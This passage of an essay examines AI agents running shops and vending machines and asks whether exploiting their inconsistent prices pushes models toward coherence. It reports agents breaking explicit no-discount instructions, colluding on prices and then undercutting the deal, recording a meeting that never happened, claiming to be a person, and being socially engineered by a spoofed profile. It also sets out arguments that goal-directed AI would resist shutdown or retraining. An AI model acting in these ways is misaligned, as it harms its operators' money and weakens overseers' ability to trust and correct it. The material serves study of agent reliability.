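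The customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to supply dangerous information, but it gave out many discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The cubes had become popular after one employee asked for one as a joke, and Claudius priced them without checking what they cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

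### Bad bargains and inconsistent ones

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar trouble at seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users, but none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1 and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price.

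These shops lost money, or promised to, in several ways, and few of them involved inconsistency.

| What happened | Source of the loss | Could a customer go round in a circle? |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes priced below cost | Ignorance of the cost | Only with the supplier's help |
| Everything for $1 | A bad price, the same for everyone | No |
| Free goods and discount codes | Persuasion within a conversation | No |
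| Discounts abolished, then restored | A clash between conversations | Only if the shop bought goods back |
| $50 credits sold for $1, then accepted at face value | Two prices for the same credit | Yes |

The Happy Hour is the clearest case of a bad bargain without any inconsistency. If every customer in every conversation pays $1 for everything, no two commitments conflict, but the shop loses a lot of money. A shop that gives its goods away to anyone who asks persistently also loses money without inconsistency, and a customer can exploit it in a single conversation. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the system in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

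The cubes are harder to classify. If the shop bought a cube for $80 and sold it for $60, it would be back where it started with $20 less, much like the voucher shop after a round. But Claudius lost the money because it hadn't looked up the cost, and Gustafsson's definition of a money-pump argument excludes losses caused by ignorance. If Claudius had known both prices and kept reordering anyway, a customer working with the supplier could have sold the shop the same cube over and over.

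The best example of a clash between conversations is the shop's 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees. An employee questioned the discount because 99 per cent of the shop's customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, since Anthropic says that memory was a substantial problem, but Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to say yes.

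Either way, the reversal cost the shop the discounts, which it would also have lost if it had never announced the change. This did not make the shop a money pump, because nobody could exploit the contradiction without a buy-back like the voucher shop's.

### A credit that pays for itself

During the Happy Hour, a customer found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom the report calls Ben, then asked for $50,000 of credit at the same rate, for $1,000. The agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, deducted $13 for his other orders, and told him he had $48,987 left. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

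The agent sold a dollar of credit for 2 cents and accepted it back as a full dollar, so a customer could buy $50 of credit with a single dollar.

| Purchase | Customer pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 in cash | $50 of credit |
| 2 | $50 of credit | $2,500 of credit |
| 3 | $2,500 of credit | $125,000 of credit |

This is the closest thing to a money pump in the two companies' accounts, but it didn't depend on separate sessions, because both prices came up in one exchange. It also took persuasion, since Ben proposed the large order. An ordinary shop can sell gift cards at a discount without this risk if it refuses to accept one gift card as payment for another.

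The credit was never worth $49,000 to Ben, because the shop could not have supplied the goods. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent told Andon Labs that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. In the same message, it called Ben's $1,000 a major injection of cash, although it had let him pay with credit. It then cancelled the orders.

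### The account outlasts the shopkeeper

Before the real shops, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, tested models on a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation kept charging the fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a financial crime. After twelve days, it listed $24 as stolen and the remaining $476 as under attack.

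The model wrote that the business no longer existed, but the balance kept falling because it was a number in the simulation's program. Like the voucher shop, a real shop can replace both the text and the model while keeping one account. Project Vend remained the same business as it moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5. A discount that one model promised could leave its successor with less money.

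The account belongs to a company, even if the instructions call the model the owner. In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but Andon Labs employs and pays them, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

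Luna's early mistakes included ordering too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 when bzh.life published *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as still losing money fast. The company is poorer, but it may not be worse off by its own standards. Its founders told reporters that they didn't expect the shop to make much money and that they run it to find out what such agents get wrong.

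### Records in place of consistent preferences

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Besides using newer models, Anthropic gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research its price and delivery time before quoting either. Quoted prices and waiting times rose, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

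Anthropic made these changes over several months, and the employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Still, Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most, and compares them to the procedures that give a company its institutional memory.

The inventory system partly substituted for consistent preferences. A person who values a cube at $80 will refuse $60 for it today and again next week. Claudius could do the same without a settled opinion about cubes if every conversation about them included the same $80 figure. This kind of record also prevents losses that consistency alone would allow, such as selling every cube below cost.

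But a record helps only if the model receives it. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread one. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the rules it had written. Notes can also be false. While Claudius was claiming to be a person in a blue blazer, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place. A purchase price that the software takes from an invoice is safer than one the model writes down.

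Giving the model more of its history doesn't reliably help either. When Backlund and Petersson varied how much text GPT-4o mini could see, it did worse with more. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar weakness. It had each of five models run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 simulated days, with a notebook and a continuing history. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put more units of a product into the machines than the warehouse held. It corrected itself when the system rejected the request, but made the same impossible request on day 168.

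Shi and colleagues compared the models with a fixed set of stock-control rules, which ordered goods by formula from recent sales. The rules turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. Four of the five models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000 on average, and only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules, with 309,000. This is good evidence that a simple procedure, applied the same way every time, can earn more than a flexible shopkeeper. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most money even though its prices were the furthest from the best available ones, so the results don't show that careful pricing matters most. Each model had three runs, all in the same simulated world.

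### Limits the model can't waive

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which required approval for all financial decisions and banned margins below 50 per cent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as the hundred or more it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's whole price, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money in spite of Cash. It notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

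A model that enforces a rule can be talked out of it, just as the shopkeeper can. Andon Labs found that its agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated competition between three models in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the sellers keep to a minimum price and soon sold below it.

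Limits outside the model's control worked better. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could not place the order without a person's approval, so the company lost nothing.

A price list in the checkout software would prevent most of the losses described here. It has to set a minimum price for each item, no lower than its cost, and limit any refund to what the customer paid. Without the refund limit, a customer could repeatedly buy a $20 item for $15 with a discount code and return it for $20. With both rules, no cycle of purchases and returns can drain the account, even if the agent contradicts itself across conversations. Someone other than the agent must set the list, because the agent could otherwise offer another Happy Hour discount.

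Unusual deals are harder to cover. A customer asked Claudius to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, and Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the difference, or $40 for every 10 cents. This was an ordinary gamble at a plausible price, and no price list would have ruled it out. A colleague stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

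A spending limit is a cruder safeguard because it doesn't prevent a money pump and stops one only when the money runs out. A customer who takes $10 a round from an agent with $100,000 needs 10,000 rounds to empty the account. The limit also covers only what the agent can spend. Luna's limit is $100,000, but the rent on Andon Market comes to $270,000 over the three-year lease, and Andon Labs owes it whatever Luna does.

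## Training a model against a trader who exploits its contradictions

A price list in the checkout software protects one shop but doesn't change the model that made the bad deals. Customers can go on exploiting the same model at any shop without such a list. Some writers on AI expect exploitation to push AI systems themselves towards consistency, until there is little left to exploit. For this to happen to a language model, the losses would somehow have to change its weights.

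### The pressure towards coherence

Omohundro (2009) gives an early version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture to AI researchers. He counts a system as exploited if it loses resources without any compensating benefit by its own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles even if they never meet a trader. Traders have an incentive to look for such faults, and by exploiting them they push their victims to become more rational. Omohundro thinks competing species have the same effect on one another.

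Rivals only push a system to fix the faults they are currently exploiting. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite its own program would remove every inconsistency it found, unless doing so took too many resources. It would then behave as if it maximised expected utility. He finds this worrying because he thinks such a system would protect its goals, resist being switched off and gather resources, even if its only goal were to play chess.

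Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, made a related case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a version of it. If a person can easily predict that an agent will contradict itself, then any process strong and general enough to remove self-defeating behaviour should already have removed that contradiction. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception, in which developers make a system powerful by scaling up a fixed set of algorithms while preventing it from improving itself. He estimated a 75 per cent chance that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have been through strong, general optimisation.

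A 2025 paper listed on PhilPeople reduces the argument to two steps: an agent can avoid exploitation only if it acts as if it maximised expected utility, and we should expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation. Critics have disputed both steps.

Against the first, they point out that the expected utility theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Under the theorem, an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences obey certain axioms. The claim that violating those axioms exposes an agent to losses comes from money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions. The weakest of these arguments is the one for completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone may have neither attitude towards a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them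 prefer the egg, but it may well not.

Suppose this person has the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. They can avoid every pump of this kind by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down, and this policy never requires them to act against a preference.

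This policy is a good defence for a person, but it requires a record of the options already turned down. A model has that record within one conversation. But if a shop swaps the egg and the dollar for the album in one session and the second offer comes in another, the instance that receives it has no record of what the shop gave up, so it can't apply the policy. Separate sessions are therefore open to a money pump that a single agent with the same preferences could avoid.

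Critics of the second step note that successful organisations often have exploitable preferences. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive in competitive markets. An agent with exploitable preferences loses nothing if nobody knows those preferences or has the goods to exploit them. Becoming consistent is also difficult, since exact expected-utility calculations soon become too large for any computer. Consistency also does not protect an agent from fraud or better-informed traders.

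An AI with circular preferences may even have a reason not to fix them. Suppose that, like the owner in the first money pump, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will pay to trade C for A, which the original AI considers worse.

An earlier critique, *AI prediction case study 5*, objected that the theorem doesn't show that an AI will be driven to become rational. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their choices might thwart. Coherence alone also doesn't rule out any behaviour, because an agent could prefer its actual history to every other possible history.

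Grace (2021) defends the more modest conclusion that coherence arguments show a force toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't guarantee the outcome (*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*). This is much easier to accept. Exploitation gives somebody a reason to remove an inconsistency, especially one that traders are likely to find. How much the force changes behavior depends on who has that reason and what they can change.

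### How a loss could reach the weights

Exploitation makes a system more coherent only if a loss occurs, someone notices it, and it changes whatever produces the choices. The job candidate in the dean's office can meet all three conditions because he pays the 60 dollars, notices the loss, and can reconsider his preferences about prestige and pay.

The steps are split among different parties when a shop using a stateless model bears the loss. The money leaves the shop's account, and its accounts department may notice. The company can then respond, but the loss itself changes neither the weights that produced the choices nor the instance, whose conversation is over.

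| Response | Who can do it | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fix prices in the software | Operator | None |
| Put earlier commitments in each prompt | Operator | None |
| Switch to another model | Operator | None, but the old model loses a customer |
| Retrain the model | Developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights | They change |

The cheapest responses don't change the model's weights, so operators who protect themselves well also reduce the pressure to change the model. The developer, the company that trained it, will feel that pressure only if customers complain or leave, or if it runs a shop itself, as Anthropic did. Switching to another model resembles natural selection, except that the old weights can keep running elsewhere.

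Omohundro remarks that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between several local rationalities. Two sessions that each quote a sensible price but contradict each other fit this description. In his account, the conflict is within one system, which can examine itself. Sessions with a stateless model can't examine one another, so the developer has to examine them and use training that penalizes contradictions.

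### A penalty equal to the trader's profit

Training scores a model's output on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the score. Engineers usually express the score as a penalty to reduce, called the "loss", though it doesn't require anyone to lose anything. Andrews, who also co-wrote the stock experiment, suggests adding to this penalty the arbitrage profit, which is the amount a trader could guarantee himself by betting against the model's answers. The larger this profit, the more strongly training would adjust the weights.

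The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. A developer can invent a set of events whose logical relations are clear, such as rain in Boston, no rain in New York, and both together. The model gives a probability for each, and the developer calculates the trader's profit as in the stock experiment. If the profit is zero, the answers are consistent with the laws of probability. The profit changes smoothly as the answers change, so training can reduce it gradually.

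Andrews proposes similar penalties for choices. Suppose two sessions shop for one household, in places with different prices.

| Session | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Basket chosen | Cost | Cost of the other session's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | 10 | 8 |

Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they cost the household 20 for six packets of each, when it could have bought the same packets for 16 if the sessions had swapped baskets. No consistent shopper would make both choices, because each session passed over the other's basket when that basket was cheaper than the one it bought. One of Andrews's penalties measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the conflict disappeared. Here they would have to fall by 20 per cent, from 10 to 8, so the penalty is 0.2.

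Andrews proposes giving a model the same problem in several wordings during training and penalizing it when its answers contradict each other. A second model could search for problems that produce contradictions. He has not trained a model with these penalties, but he reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) reduced contradictions in a model's forecasts by rewarding accuracy, without aiming at consistency. He also warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and aims, so the penalty can only supplement other training.

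### Two authors and one predictor

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training rewards some contradictions and so needs such a penalty. In his example, two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text, and one always asserts a claim that the other always denies. The first writes 70 per cent of her texts formally and 30 per cent casually, and the second does the reverse, so the correlation between style and author is 0.4.

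Suppose formal and casual writers have each written 100 texts, and 70 of the formal texts and 30 of the casual ones assert the claim. An ideal text predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. A trader asks both ways, sells the model a ticket on the claim at the higher price, and buys one from it at the lower.

| Claim | Ticket sold at 0.70 after the formal question | Ticket bought at 0.30 after the casual question | Trader's total |
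|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.70 − 1 = −0.30 | 1 − 0.30 = +0.70 | +0.40 |
| False | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.40 |

Dragonevskiy states the result for one ticket each way, where the trader gains 0.40 for certain. His experiments limit the total stake to 1, and under that limit the arbitrage profit is 0.20.

Each answer is coherent by itself, since a predictor that gives the claim 0.7 after a formal question gives its denial 0.3, and each author is consistent too. The contradiction appears because the predictor imitates whichever author the style suggests, as if the bookie had met Ann in one conversation and Bob in the other. More data won't help, because the predictor is already perfect. A weaker one that couldn't distinguish the styles would avoid the contradiction by answering 0.5 both times. The conflict here is in the probabilities themselves and comes from what training rewards, whereas Goldstein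 blamed the way models choose their words.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is not wrong to use style as evidence, since style in these texts does indicate who is writing. But once a company deploys the model, customers choose their own style, and their choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. He applies the rule of one price only to questions that the deployer has declared equivalent. He therefore describes the defect as a mismatch between imitating texts, which training rewards, and answering questions, which the deployer wants.

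The reply succeeds, but it makes the gap a fault only for some purposes. A novelist who uses the model to write in the voices of both authors would want 0.7 and 0.3, and wouldn't declare the two questions equivalent. Dragonevskiy goes too far when he says that only a new term in the training objective can close the gap. An operator could have software rewrite every question in one standard style before the model receives it, and the trader would then find one price. The theorem also describes pure text prediction, and developers train commercial models further before selling them.

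### The experiments

Dragonevskiy tested the idea on small open-weight models. His single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, although he had language models act as referees. He wrote down his criteria for success before each experiment but kept them in his own files, so nobody else can confirm the dates.

He first tested four models without training them. He gave them 600 groups of related statements, such as a claim and its denial. The statements were about real capitals, rivers and mountains and about invented things. Some questions were in Russian with yes-or-no answers, and others were in English with true-or-false answers. A third format proved unreliable.

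| Model | Weights | Median profit within one format | Mean profit between the Russian and English formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy had decided to close the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. He accepted this result for contradictions within a format, then examined contradictions between formats, where profits were much larger. This was a second look at the data, so it is weaker evidence than a result he had predicted. The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but the trader's median profit against it was 0.43 on comparisons of mountains and 0.48 on comparisons of rivers. The most a trader can guarantee from two prices for one claim is 0.5, so the model was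 answering close to a firm yes in one format and a firm no in the other.

He then trained the 1.5-billion model to answer factual questions correctly. In some runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit the best possible trader could make by betting on a claim against its denial or on one format against the other. On statements outside the training set, the median profit from betting on a claim against its denial was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it.

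Two of the four runs with the trader produced answers that were consistent but useless. In some cases the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. A claim and its denial then add up to 1 and both formats give the same price, so the trader can't make a sure profit, even though the answers are uninformative. In other cases the answers were extreme and agreed with one another but no longer tracked the truth.

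Dragonevskiy fixed this by adding a third penalty, which he called an anchor. It was the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, applied to real-world claims whose truth he knew. He also gave the trader's profit less weight and kept the best version from each run. Eight of ten runs then met his standard for stability. The model answered 85 per cent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83 per cent without the trader and the anchor. The next table gives the median profit from a claim and its denial and the mean profit between formats.

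| Training | Claim and denial | Between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, anchor and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone accounted for part of the improvement on denials, since it teaches the model that a true claim has a false denial. It did not reduce contradictions between formats, where the whole gain came from the trader. An operator would still need an average margin of about 4 cents a ticket to protect itself from a customer who asks in both languages.

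Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but slightly less consistent, which is evidence against the idea that improving a system's general ability will also remove its contradictions. This was only one small model, and in the stock experiment the more accurate models were also more coherent. But the result suggests that Yudkowsky's condition that optimisation be general enough matters a great deal. Contradictions between sessions may last a long time if training never compares one session with another.

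In another experiment, a small network had to learn which bets to make. Half of the available bets were decoys with no guaranteed profit, and the network learned to put about 75 per cent of its budget on the real ones. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, where it cut the profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061.

For the 7-billion model, the profit from denials fell from 0.118 to zero. The profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just missing the target of halving it. One run in four collapsed, with factual accuracy of 51 per cent. Four later runs with different settings did not collapse, but Dragonevskiy considers them too few to support a firm claim.

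He also found that the 7-billion-parameter model had looked coherent before training partly because it was nearly certain of almost everything, even claims about invented things, where it should have answered 0.5. A model that gives a claim a probability of 1 and its denial 0 can't be Dutch-booked, however ignorant it is. SmolLM3 was much less confident about invented things than real ones, so size alone doesn't explain this overconfidence.

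Overconfidence can cost an operator more than inconsistency does. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. If the operator's model prices it at 0.7 in one session and 0.3 in another, a trader can buy at 0.3 and sell at 0.7, for a certain gain of 0.2 per ticket. If both prices are 1, he can sell tickets at 1 and gain 0.5 on each, on average. The second case offers no arbitrage profit, so a developer who trained only against sure losses would count moving from the first case to the second as an improvement.

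### Do the weights lose anything?

Training supplies the last step of the argument for a pressure towards coherence, because the trader's profit changes the weights that produce the model's choices. The weights don't bear the loss, though, because no money changes hands in training. The profit is a number that a program calculates and uses to adjust the weights. Training can therefore correct a model before anyone loses money, whereas the job candidate loses 60 dollars and may then learn from it.

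To bear a loss, something has to be worse off by its own standards. The penalty reflects the developer's standards, and by those the adjusted weights are better than the old ones. It's also hard to say which weights would be worse off. Dragonevskiy used a common technique that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. After 1,000 rounds of penalties, the original model was unchanged. The trained adapters from his main experiment were lost in a move to another computer, which left Dragonevskiy worse off because he couldn't run a later test on them.

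There is a better argument that training can harm a model. Omohundro expects an AI with goals to resist changes to them, because a successor with different goals will act against the present ones. If the weights contain preferences that hold across sessions, retraining might defeat them, and the model would be worse off by its earlier standards. This would be a real loss, but the developer would have caused it by changing the goals, and it would happen even if the old preferences were consistent and no trader could have profited from them.

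It also requires the weights to have standards. They might if Goldstein's single agent behind every session existed, but contradictions between sessions are evidence against such an agent. If training removes those contradictions, it becomes more reasonable to treat the weights as one trader with one set of prices. But removing them also reduces what the weights can lose to a Dutch book, and a trader whose prices all agree can't suffer a sure loss from one.

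A coherent model could still make bad bets. If it wanted money and had some, buying overpriced tickets would leave it worse off, as it would anyone else. At present it has no account, and the operator pays for the tickets.
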